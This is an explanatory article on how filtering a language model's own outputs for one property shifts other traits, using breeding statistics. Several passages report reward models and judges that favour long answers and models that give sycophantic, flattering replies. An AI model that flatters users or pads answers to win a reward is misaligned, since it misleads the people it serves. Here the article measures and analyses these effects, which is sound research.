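# Trait drift in models trained only on filtered self-generated outputs

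## How a model is trained on its own filtered outputs

A language model can produce its own training data. Developers give the model a set of prompts, sample several answers to each, discard the answers that fail some test and fine-tune the model (continue its training) on the rest. They then repeat the process with the updated model. Practitioners usually call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning or self-training. The test usually checks a single property, most often whether the final answer is right. But the model trains on the full text of every answer that passes, including properties the test doesn't check, such as its length, its tone and how much it flatters the user.

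Animal and plant breeders have long dealt with the same problem. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) quotes Darwin's remark that someone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal unintentionally. Quantitative genetics, the study of inherited traits that vary by degree, such as body weight or milk yield, later described this effect with equations. If the equations carry over to language models, a developer could calculate before training which untested properties will shift and by how much.

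### One round

In a small experiment reported in *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on its own correct answers to computer-generated counting puzzles, each with one whole number as its solution. Chaudhry drew 192 answers from the model for each of 100 puzzles of mixed difficulty, 19,200 in all. A program removed exact duplicates and answers whose final number did not match the known solution, which left 7,961 for fine-tuning. Chaudhry then tested the fine-tuned model on 300 puzzles not used in training. A repeated version used 73 of the puzzles and ran for three cycles, with the second and third batches of answers drawn from the model produced by the previous cycle.

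A round is one cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, like a generation in breeding. The filter is the rule that decides which outputs to keep. It can be a program that checks answers, a reward model (a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would), or a judge (a language model instructed to assess answers). *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds majority voting among the samples to these options, and warns that biases may grow when one model both writes and judges the answers.

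A model solves easy problems more often than hard ones, so easy problems are overrepresented in the filtered training set. Only 595 of Chaudhry's 7,961 kept answers came from hard puzzles, although a third of the puzzles were hard. If easy problems also draw shorter answers, the kept answers will be shorter on average, even if right and wrong answers to any given puzzle have the same length. Testing the model on the same held-out prompts before and after training keeps this change in the mix out of the comparison.

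### Where the loop comes from, and what "only" excludes

An earlier version of this loop was used in game-playing programs. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play the board game Hex with a method they called expert iteration. A slow tree search found good moves, the network learned to imitate them, and the improved network then guided the next search. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned on it, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. When the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint, had it reason towards that answer, and removed the hint before training.

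STaR used one answer per question. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) sampled several, kept the one that a reward model ranked highest and fine-tuned the current model on it. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied filtering to machine translation. It kept every output that scored above a threshold and raised the threshold in steps before sampling new outputs. It also kept the original human translations in the training mix to keep the model from drifting. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) dropped the human-written outputs. Like STaR, it restarted each round's training from the original base model, so only text passed from one round to the next.

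A model that trains only on its own filtered outputs therefore sees no answers written by humans or other models. This excludes the human-written translations in Gulcehre's mix. It also excludes the setup in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), where a model with 30 billion parameters trained on about 60,000 filtered examples written by a model with 235 billion. People may still write the prompts and set the standard that the filter applies. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use "self" more loosely and allow teacher models, as long as the loop runs without human annotation. The strict sense is the useful one for studying selection, because text from other sources brings its own tone and length. If a model grows wordier after training on a wordier model's answers, the filter may have played no part.

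Loops of this kind are now common. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as common in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for an Indian entrance exam in mathematics, the developers sampled four solutions per question and kept the roughly 350,000 that reached the known answer. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on language agents that run continuously, reports two rounds in which every filter was a mechanical check. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger case, a model with 501 billion parameters. An earlier version of the model attempted the training tasks, and Reflection filtered these attempts for correctness and quality and used them for a short first phase of fine-tuning. A reinforcement learning run with more than 100 million sampled attempts followed.

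### Traits, and an example with confident tone

A trait is any property of an output that a scoring rule can turn into a number, such as its length, whether it agrees with the user, or whether it sounds confident. A model's trait level is the average trait score of its outputs on a fixed set of prompts. Soubki and colleagues define both terms similarly. They keep the trait score separate from the reward that drives training, and use it only as a measurement.

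Suppose that a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct, and that correct answers sound confident more often than wrong ones.

| | Confident | Not confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Wrong | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Half of all the answers sound confident. A filter that checks only correctness keeps 500 answers, of which 350, or 70%, sound confident.

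Three quantities describe what happened. The mean is the average score. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It measures how much the scores differ, and is zero when they are all the same. Covariance measures whether two scores rise and fall together. Each answer's distance from the mean on one score is multiplied by its distance from the mean on the other, with distances below the mean counted as negative, and the covariance is the average of these products. In the example, a confident answer scores 1 and any other 0, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Both means are 0.5, so every answer lies 0.5 above or below the mean on each score. The 700 answers that are both confident and correct, or neither, contribute +0.25 each, and the other 300 contribute −0.25 each, so the covariance is 0.10. A covariance of zero would have meant that confident answers were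 correct just as often as the rest.

### The filter as a weight

A filter amounts to a weight on each output, 1 if the output stays and 0 if it goes. The kept outputs' mean trait score is then a weighted mean, and a line of algebra gives

mean of the kept outputs − mean of all outputs = Cov(weight, trait) ÷ mean weight.

In the example this is 0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.20, the 20-point rise in confident tone. A trait shifts in the kept set exactly when it covaries with the weight. The cause of the covariance doesn't affect the calculation. Confident phrasing might help the model reason, or easy questions might produce both confidence and correct answers.

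A perfect learner would also end up at 70%. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that training a model to predict the next word of filtered text recovers the filtered distribution, if the model can represent it. A real round has limited examples and training steps, so the trained model may fall short of 70% or end up somewhere else. Breeders use the breeder's equation to calculate how much of the difference between the selected parents and the whole population reaches the next generation.

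### GRPO: the same scheme with other weights

Much of the evidence on language models comes instead from reinforcement learning, particularly GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them. It subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

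*DeepSeekMath* compares rejection sampling and GRPO by writing each method's training step as a weighted sum over outputs. Each output's weight multiplies the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that output more probable. Under rejection sampling, the weight is 1 if the output is kept and 0 if it is rejected. Under GRPO, it is the group-relative score plus a term that holds the model near a reference version. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so, ignoring the reference term, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the weights are +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

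If the 1,000 answers in the example formed one large group, each correct answer would get a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. The covariance of these weights with confident tone is 0.20, so GRPO would also make the answers more confident in tone. The covariance matches the earlier figure only because exactly half the answers are correct. How much more confident the answers become depends on the size and number of the training steps.

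The comparison with breeding does not hold when an output's weight is negative, because an animal cannot have a negative number of offspring. Soubki and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the weight as the output's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. This ratio is never negative and averages one, whatever the training algorithm.

Findings from one method may still not hold for the other. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) drew new answers at every iteration for both RAFT, a form of rejection sampling, and GRPO. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, RAFT reached 52.3% accuracy and GRPO 56.3%, a gap of 4 points. Two corrections borrowed from reinforcement learning raised RAFT to 56.1%. In Chaudhry's experiment, rejection sampling drew its answers only once, and GRPO led by 8 to 11 points. Increasing the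 number of rounds to three recovered about 3 of the 11 points.

In Chaudhry's figures, one trait also moved in opposite directions under the two methods. The untrained model hit the length limit on 4.3% of the test puzzles. That share fell to 2.0% after rejection sampling on the mixed puzzles and rose to 8.7% after GRPO on the same puzzles, although both methods counted an answer that hit the limit as wrong. Unlike rejection sampling, GRPO has negative weights and drew fresh answers at each of its 300 steps. The experiment does not show which of these differences made the answers longer, and a trait that rises under one method may not rise under the other.

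### Senses of "drift"

Trait drift is any change in a trait level over rounds, whatever its cause. Geneticists use "drift" more narrowly, for change by chance. The counterpart in a model is random drift, the part of trait drift that comes from luck in which outputs the model produces and the filter keeps. Suppose half of the model's answers are confident, and confidence is unrelated to correctness. The confident share would still typically differ from 50% by about 2 points among 500 kept answers, and by about 11 points among 20. A 20-point jump is therefore far too large to be luck with 500 kept answers, but could well be luck with 20. Singh and colleagues use "drift" in another sense, for the distance between the trained model and the base model, which they limit by restarting from the base model.

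A model can lose diversity without any change in the average of a trait. Xiong and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone quickly lowers a model's entropy, a measure of how widely its choices spread. For example, a model that writes 100 words half the time and 300 words the other half could turn into one that always writes 200. Its average length would be the same, but a later filter for brevity would have no shorter answers to select.

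In the example, the filter changed confident tone by twenty points in the training set. The same 1,000 answers have many other traits that nobody has scored. Which of these will change when a filter selects for something else, and how much of that change will appear in the trained model?

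## Selection differential and response in one round

In the example of 1,000 answers, 50% sounded confident, compared with 70% of those that passed the filter. This 20-point gap is the selection differential, S, which is the mean trait score of the kept outputs minus the mean of all sampled outputs. The response, R, is the change in the model's trait level over one round of training. A developer wants to know R but can calculate only S before training.

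The Price equation relates the selection differential to the response. George Price published it in the early 1970s and meant it to cover selection of any kind, not only of genes.

### The Price equation

Each sampled output has a share q of the sample, here 0.001. After selection and training, q′ is the share of the new population that descends from that output. The output's relative weight is w = q′ ÷ q. Both sets of shares add up to one, so w averages one. The output's trait score is s, its descendants' average score is s′, and the difference is Δs = s′ − s. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the Price equation from these definitions alone. Below, T is the trait level, Σ is a sum over all outputs, and E is an average over them.

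| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| ΔT = Σq′s′ − Σqs | new mean minus old mean |
| = Σqw(s + Δs) − Σqs | because q′ = qw and s′ = s + Δs |
| = Σqws − Σqs + Σqw Δs | multiplying out |
| = E[ws] − E[w]E[s] + E[w Δs] | sums written as averages; E[w] is one, so inserting it changes nothing |
| = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs] | E[ws] − E[w]E[s] is the covariance of w and s |

The selection term, Cov(w, s), is the change that comes from some outputs having more descendants than others. The transmission term, E[w Δs], is the change that comes from descendants differing in any way from their ancestors. A mean is a sum of shares multiplied by scores, so it can change when either the shares or the scores change. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, therefore describes the Price equation as the product rule of calculus, applied to differences of any size.

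In the example, the relative weight is 2 for a kept answer and 0 for a rejected one. The covariance of these weights with confident tone is 0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.20, so the selection term equals S.

Transmission is harder to picture because a trained model's new answer, unlike a lamb, has no identifiable parent. But Frank (2012) notes in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the two populations need not be ancestors and descendants, provided that each member of the second is assigned to members of the first. If we assign an equal share of the trained model's answers to each kept answer, in any order, the transmission term equals the trained model's trait level minus the mean of the kept outputs.

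### Two choices of weight

Suppose that after training the model sounds confident in 64% of its answers, up from 50%. The Price equation can account for this rise in two ways, depending on where w comes from.

Soubki and colleagues calculate w as the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability before training. Confident answers as a group are now 1.28 times as likely as before (64 ÷ 50), and the others are 0.72 times as likely. The transmission term is zero because a text sounds equally confident whichever version of the model produces it, so the selection term accounts for the whole change.

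The other choice is to take w from the filter.

| | w from the trained model | w from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Selection term | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Transmission term | 0 | −0.06 |
| Change in trait level | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Available before training | neither term | selection term only |

Both columns are exact. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* distinguishes inductive use, which starts from both populations and works back to the weights, from deductive use, which starts from known weights and rules of change and calculates the next population. Soubki and colleagues work inductively, and describe their equation as a way of accounting for changes between checkpoints (saved versions of a model), not of forecasting them. Their measurements can show how a trait moved with the probabilities, but only after the training step. A developer who uses the filter's weights knows S in advance,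 but a forecast also needs an assumption about the transmission term, which then contains everything that training does differently from the filter.

### Answers to different prompts

Filtering also overrepresents easy questions in the training set, as it did in Chaudhry's experiment, and the part of S that comes from this shift may not carry over to the trained model. Suppose that half of the 1,000 answers are to easy questions and half to hard ones. The model always sounds confident on the easy questions, where it is right 70% of the time, and never on the hard ones, where it is right 30% of the time. Of the correct answers, 350 are confident and 150 are not, as in the original example, so S is again 0.20.

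A model that imitates the kept answers perfectly still sounds confident on easy questions and not on hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, half of its answers still sound confident, so R is zero.

Biologists meet the same difficulty with animals that live in groups. Gardner describes how they split the covariance between trait and fitness into a part between groups and a part within them. If each prompt is treated as a group, all 20 points in this case are between prompts. A developer can exclude that part by calculating the differential for each prompt and averaging the results. Prompts for which the filter kept nothing have no differential, and the model's behaviour on them depends on what it generalises from the other prompts. From here on, the 20 points are a difference within prompts, so 50% of the sampled answers to each prompt and 70% of the kept answers sound confident.

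### Selection by rank

Many filters rank answers instead of passing or failing them. A reward model might score six answers to each prompt, with the best two going into the training set. Breeders, who also choose from the top of a ranking, calculate the selection differential of any trait as

S = i × r × σ.

The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the average score of the selected candidates exceeds the average of all candidates. The correlation between the filter's score and the trait is r, which runs from −1 to 1, and the trait's standard deviation is σ. If the relation between score and trait is linear, answers that are one standard deviation higher in score are on average r standard deviations higher in the trait. A selected group that is i standard deviations higher in score is therefore i × r standard deviations higher in the trait, or i × r × σ in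 the trait's own units.

For normally distributed scores, keeping the best two of six gives an intensity of about 0.95. If the lengths of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 80 words, and length has a correlation of 0.25 with the reward model's score, the kept answers will be 0.95 × 0.25 × 80 = 19 words longer on average. Keeping only the best of six raises the intensity to 1.27 and the difference to 25 words. Each additional sample adds less than the one before. The best of 100 has an intensity of 2.51, about twice that of the best of six, but requires nearly seventeen times as many samples.

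The formula also works for a pass/fail filter, where it is exact because a straight line always fits two points. With a pass rate p, the intensity i is √((1 − p) ÷ p). In the running example p is 0.5, so i is 1. The correlation between correctness and confident tone is 0.4 and the standard deviation of tone is 0.5, so S is 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. At a pass rate of 10%, i would be 3. Hard problems have lower pass rates, so filtering on them can shift other traits much more than filtering on easy problems, even if those traits have the same correlations with correctness.

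With ranked scores, the linear relationship between score and length is an assumption. If length rises with score among poor answers but not among good ones, the formula overstates how much longer the best two will be. A developer who already has the samples can avoid the assumption by measuring the lengths of the kept and rejected answers and taking the difference. The formula is more useful for planning, because it gives the effect of a stricter filter before anyone applies it.

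### Heritability in animals

Breeders forecast the response with the breeder's equation,

R = h²S,

where h² is the heritability, a single symbol despite the exponent. If a farmer breeds from sheep that weigh 10 kilograms more than the flock average, and heritability is 0.3, their lambs should grow up to be 3 kilograms heavier than the flock average.

The missing 7 kilograms come from causes that parents do not pass on. Geneticists write an animal's trait score as s = g + e. Here g is the part that its offspring inherit on average, and e is the rest, such as the effect of good pasture. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* derives the breeder's equation from this split. Descendants of an animal with the score g + e average g, so Δs = −e, and the transmission term is −Cov(w, e). The selection term is Cov(w, g) + Cov(w, e). The parts with e cancel, which leaves

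R = Cov(w, g).

Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from g, or Var(g) ÷ Var(s). If selection depends only on the trait, so that a kilogram from genes counts as much as a kilogram from pasture, then g makes up the same share of the selection differential S, and the response R equals h²S.

### Realised heritability in a model

A model's answers to one prompt all come from the same parameters. They differ because the program picks each word at random, using probabilities the model assigns. In a breeder's terms, the answers are clones, and any difference between them is part of e. Selecting the tallest of several genetically identical plants does not make the next generation taller, so by this analogy filtering should have no effect on a model.

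Chance features of the kept answers can affect the next model because fine-tuning trains it on the text of those answers, so it can imitate them. Lambs, by contrast, don't inherit the effects of their parents' pasture. For the perfect learner that ends up at 70%, the transmission term is zero, and the response (R) equals the selection differential (S).

The ratio R ÷ S is the realised heritability, which breeders use to estimate h² from the outcome of a selection experiment. In a language model, it instead measures how much of the difference between kept and sampled answers shows up after training. The ratio equals one if the model imitates the kept answers exactly. Unlike a proportion of variance, it can exceed one if training exaggerates a trait, or fall below zero if the trait moves the other way.

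In the case where confident tone reached only 64%, S is 0.20 and R is 0.14, so the realised heritability is 0.7. This could mean that training passes on 70% of any difference in tone, but the figures would be the same if training passed on all 20 points and fine-tuning separately lowered confident tone by 6 points, whatever the filter had selected.

A rearranged Price equation in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* separates these possibilities. It amounts to

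R = bS + c,

where b is the slope of descendants' scores on their ancestors' scores and c is the average change that would occur without selection. To estimate c, a developer can train a copy of the model on an equally large random selection of its own answers, right and wrong alike. Breeders keep unselected control lines for the same purpose. The distinction affects forecasts. Suppose that a weaker filter gives an S of 0.10. With b = 0.7 and c = 0, the model should reach 57% confident answers. With b = 1 and c = −0.06, it should reach 54%.

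Small tests are too imprecise to detect such differences. If a developer scores 300 independent answers before training and 300 after it, and finds that 50% and then 64% are confident, the 95% interval for the realised heritability runs from about 0.3 to 1.1, which includes 1, the value for perfect imitation. With 3,000 answers each time, the interval narrows to about 0.58 to 0.82.

### Can an identity predict anything?

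The Price equation follows from definitions, so no observation could contradict it. The economist Matthijs van Veelen has argued for years that this makes it far less useful than biologists suppose. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent, which is true but doesn't help you win. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), van Veelen argues that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless.

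Frank and Gardner both accept that the equation is an identity. Frank called it a mathematical tautology in 1995, and his 2012 article quotes Price's statement that it was mainly for constructing theories and clarifying selection, "rather than for numerical calculation". Gardner answers the football comparison by pointing out that a child learning the game needs to be told that the aim is to score more goals than the other team. He thinks the equation likewise defines selection, and that predictions have to come from models with further assumptions.

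*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) sharpens this objection by showing that there are many equations like Price's, one for each statistical model of how fitness depends on genes, and that all of them are identities. In one simulation, fitness depended on the square of a genetic score, with no linear component. The equation based on a linear model still balanced perfectly, but it put the linear effect at 0.984 when the true value was zero. The coefficients can therefore be misinterpreted even though the equation is an identity.

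This matters for working out which trait a filter favours, because that requires a regression. It matters less for S, which is a difference between two averages and does not depend on a model of fitness. The prediction comes from what a developer assumes about transmission. A result of 64% could refute the claim that the trained model will match the kept answers, or the claim that tone will move by 0.7 of S. The Price equation identifies the quantity that both claims are about, but it does not supply either claim. It also does not supply the next round's covariance, which depends on how the trained model's answers vary.

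Frank has also defended the equation by connecting it to machine learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies it to a population of alternative parameter values instead of outputs. The change in their average is then

change = metric × force + bias + noise.

The force is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric, which rescales the step, is the matrix of trait variances and covariances in natural selection. In Newton's method, a standard way of finding a maximum, it comes from the curvature of the performance function. Bias includes momentum, the tendency of some algorithms to continue in the direction of earlier steps. Gradient descent, Bayesian updating and the training algorithm Adam all fit this form. In the 2026 article, Frank adds backpropagation, the procedure that works out how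 much each parameter contributed to an error, because it relies on the chain rule, of which the product rule is a special case.

Frank describes the 2025 law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and says that the 2026 decomposition has no causal meaning without an added causal assumption. The parallel explains why formulas from breeding recur in research on learning algorithms. It does not determine R ÷ S, because the same parameter update may change a model's tone a great deal or hardly at all.

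### Why the breeder's equation fails in the wild

Unlike the Price equation, the breeder's equation can be wrong. *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* describes it as reasonably accurate in breeding and in selection experiments, but much less reliable in wild populations. *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird*, a study of common terns, reports an exception, in which the predicted shift towards earlier arrival was similar to the estimated genetic change.

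One reason for the failures is that field biologists see which animals survive but not why. Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson (2010), in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies*, point out that the equation for a single trait assumes that no correlated trait also affects fitness. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, describe a related problem in superb fairy-wrens in Canberra. Data from 26 breeding seasons and 3,808 nestlings showed that heavier nestlings were more likely to survive and that weight was partly heritable, so the breeder's equation would predict heavier birds. But genes for weight showed no association with survival. Weight and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that good conditions improved both.

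Great tits on the Dutch island of Vlieland provide a second reason. Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026), in *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change*, compared selection on clutch size (the number of eggs in a nest) with year-to-year genetic change between 1980 and 2023. They used the Price equation because the breeder's equation applies to whole generations, and many birds breed in more than one year. On average, 3% of the selection differential became genetic change, compared with the 11% expected from heritability after allowing for only females laying eggs. When they excluded newly arrived immigrants, the 3% rose to 8%.

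The evidence for a shortfall is weaker than these averages suggest. The 95% interval around the 3% runs from −7% to 14%, which includes the expected 11%. The study's estimated probability that selection was less effective than expected was 91% with immigrants and 68% without them. Immigration still clearly influenced how clutch size evolved, and in some periods it cancelled the change produced by the local birds.

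Researchers also applied a known filter on the same island from 1996 to 2003. They removed all the eggs of females with small first clutches in the east and of females with large first clutches in the west. Birds in the west had been genetically disposed to lay slightly more eggs, but the experiment reversed this difference within eight years. Evans and colleagues excluded those years from their comparison of selection with genetic change, so the 3% doesn't measure how well the breeder's equation works when people set the selection rule.

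A developer who filters a model's answers knows the selection rule and can score every kept and rejected answer, so there is no uncertainty about what caused an answer to survive. Correlated traits also complicate the forecast less. If training copies whole answers faithfully, a trait's S already includes any shift due to its correlation with other traits. If training copies some traits better than others, the forecast needs the counterpart of the G matrix, which describes how inherited traits vary together.

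Easy prompts are the counterpart of the fairy-wrens' good seasons, because they produce answers that are both confident and correct. But a developer knows which prompt each answer belongs to and can compare answers to the same prompt. In the wild, changes in the environment between generations can hide a genetic response. For a model, the equivalent is a change in the test prompts or sampling settings, and a developer can hold both constant.

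There is no immigration when a model trains only on its own outputs, but there is when the training set includes text from elsewhere. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* extends the equation to include newcomers without ancestors in the original population. If a fifth of the training examples come from another model that sounds confident 90% of the time, the training set differs from the original model by 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the filter accounts for only 0.16 of that difference.

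The response still depends on chance, especially when the filter keeps few answers, and on transmission, which is harder for a developer to predict than for a breeder. Genetic inheritance follows the same rules in every generation, and breeders can estimate heritability from the resemblance between relatives before they select anything. Fine-tuning has no comparably fixed rules, so the realised heritability of tone may change with the learning rate, the number of training steps or the size of the model, and it may differ from that of length.

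## Separating favoured traits from traits carried along

If the answers that pass a filter are more flattering than average, the filter may reward flattery itself, or it may reward length, and flattering answers may happen to be long. The selection differential is the same in both cases. A developer who wants a less flattering model needs to know which case applies, because correcting a preference for length would help only in the second.

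Field biologists faced the same ambiguity. Before 1983 they usually measured selection on one trait at a time, as Svensson recounts in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2023). In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a way to measure selection on several correlated traits together.

### The Lande–Arnold regression

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, regressed fitness on all the measured traits at once:

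w = a + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ + error.

For a filter, w is an output's relative weight, which is zero if the output is rejected and one divided by the pass rate if it is kept. The output's trait scores are z₁ to zₙ, and a is a constant. Each coefficient β is a selection gradient, which is how much w changes when one trait rises by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same.

Least squares, the usual way of fitting such an equation, leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every trait. If we take the covariance of both sides with trait i, the error therefore drops out. The left side becomes Cov(w, zᵢ), which is the selection differential sᵢ, and the result is

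sᵢ = β₁Pᵢ₁ + β₂Pᵢ₂ + … + βₙPᵢₙ.

Here Pᵢⱼ is the covariance between traits i and j, and Pᵢᵢ is the variance of trait i. The term βᵢPᵢᵢ is direct selection on trait i. The remaining terms are indirect selection, the part of the differential that comes from trait i's correlations with other traits. For all traits together, the equation is s = Pβ, so β = P⁻¹s.

An example from Lande and Arnold, reproduced in *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017), shows how far the two measures can differ. After a storm, Arnold collected 94 shield bugs from the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 alive and 55 dead. The figures below are in standard deviations of each trait.

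| Body part | Selection differential | Selection gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | +0.58 |
| Scutellum (back plate) | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 |

The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than average, even though the gradient for thorax size is strongly positive (+0.58). Bugs with large thoraxes tended to have large wings (the correlation is 0.71), and bugs with large wings were more likely to die (the gradient for wing size is −0.74). Indirect selection through the wing was therefore 0.71 × −0.74 = −0.53, and the head and scutellum contributed another −0.12. Together, these indirect effects slightly outweighed the direct effect.

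### Length and flattery

Suppose that a developer scores a model's answers for length and flattery and standardises both scores, so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The answers that pass the filter are 0.4 standard deviations longer than average and 0.2 standard deviations more flattering. The equations for the two differentials are

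0.4 = β(length) + 0.5 × β(flattery)

0.2 = 0.5 × β(length) + β(flattery).

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives 0 = 1.5 × β(flattery), so the gradient for flattery is zero and the gradient for length is 0.4. Flattery is only carried along by its correlation with length. Its whole differential of 0.2 is that correlation, 0.5, multiplied by the gradient for length, 0.4.

If the kept answers had been only 0.1 standard deviations more flattering than average, the gradient for flattery would have been −0.13. The filter would then be selecting against flattery, even though the answers it kept were more flattering overall.

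These gradients describe a straight-line relationship, so they don't measure selection on a trait's spread. A filter that rejects both very short and very long answers may have a gradient of zero for length and still reduce the spread of lengths. Lande and Arnold therefore added a term ½γz² for each trait. A negative γ means that middling values do best, and a positive γ means that extremes do. Because of the ½, researchers must double the coefficient that ordinary regression software reports for z². Another term for each pair of traits measures selection on combinations, such as when a filter favours bullet points in long answers but not in short ones.

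### Running the regression on a filter

Like the selection differential, the regression should compare answers to the same prompt. The developer centres each trait score by subtracting the prompt's average, and divides each decision, 1 or 0, by the prompt's pass rate. In the earlier case where confident tone depended only on how easy the question was, a regression that pooled all the answers would give tone a gradient of 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8. Centring removes all the variation in tone, so the regression cannot attribute any selection to it.

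Pooling prompts also gives misleading results in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published method for removing the influence of length from reward-model scores. With prompts pooled on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the method cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models ended up with a negative correlation, which in three of them was stronger than the original correlation.

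When the outcome is yes or no, least squares still gives β = P⁻¹s exactly, but the fitted line can predict probabilities below zero or above one, and the usual standard errors are unreliable. Logistic regression avoids the impossible probabilities, but its coefficients are on a different scale. The developer has to convert them into the average change in the probability of being kept, then divide by the pass rate. If one standard deviation of length adds 10 percentage points to a pass rate of 50%, the gradient is about 0.2. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole prompts.

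### What raters and judges reward

The largest recent regression of this kind concerns human raters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. They scored each answer on twelve features and compared answers to the same prompt. The answers came from different models in the first turn of a conversation, but in later turns participants rated two samples from the same model, which is closer to self-training.

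| Feature | First turn, different models | Later turns, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | +1.84 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | +1.12 |
| Coherence | +1.58 | +0.83 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | −0.81 |

The figures are rating points per standard deviation of the feature, with the other features held fixed. A filter that kept the top-rated answers would favour length most in both settings, but the coefficient for length is only a third as large when the answers come from one model. Later turns also differ in other ways, so the change of source may not fully explain the difference. Still, a developer who uses a coefficient from a comparison between models could badly overestimate how strongly a self-training loop favours length.

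Different judges also reward different things. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, fitted logistic regressions to 12,249 choices between pairs of answers to scientific questions, made first by researchers and then by four language models. The researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when its cited sources were one standard deviation more varied, and 3.5 points less likely when it had one standard deviation more citations. Length had no clear effect on their choices, but two of the model judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers. Length had almost no effect on Skywork, the only judge trained as a reward model, but it penalised extra citations by 12.8 points.

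Length dominates the human ratings analysed by Chen and colleagues but hardly matters in those analysed by Hou and colleagues. The two studies had different raters and questions, and they also used different regressions. Only Hou and colleagues included a measure of how much information an answer contained that its rival lacked. Longer answers usually contain more information, so some of the effect that Chen and colleagues attribute to length may be due to content.

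The evidence on sycophancy is less precise. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a Bayesian regression by Sharma and colleagues, which showed that people tend to prefer responses that match their beliefs. In the three preference datasets the paper analysed, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A regression that scores agreement but not whether the user is right would not separate sycophancy from appropriate agreement.

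The correlation between length and flattery is positive in the worked example, but it can also be negative. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports a rank correlation of 0.178 between length and sycophancy across 1,200 responses. The correlation was 0.548 for prompts that appealed to authority, but −0.163 for prompts from users seeking praise, because the most sycophantic replies to those were short and effusive. Lamparth and colleagues also found a negative association in 14,375 responses to people describing conflicts in which other readers had judged them at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A filter that favours length could therefore make a model more flattering on some prompts and less so on others.

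### How a gradient can be false

The regression controls only for traits that someone has scored. If the developer in the worked example had scored flattery but not length, the gradient for flattery would have been 0.2 instead of zero, from the same decisions. The gradient of 0.4 for length could be false in the same way if the filter rewards completeness rather than length, and complete answers are longer. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw warned in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* (1987) that unmeasured factors can seriously complicate conclusions about selection. According to Svensson, they wanted biologists to treat any gradient as a provisional hypothesis until an experiment had confirmed it.

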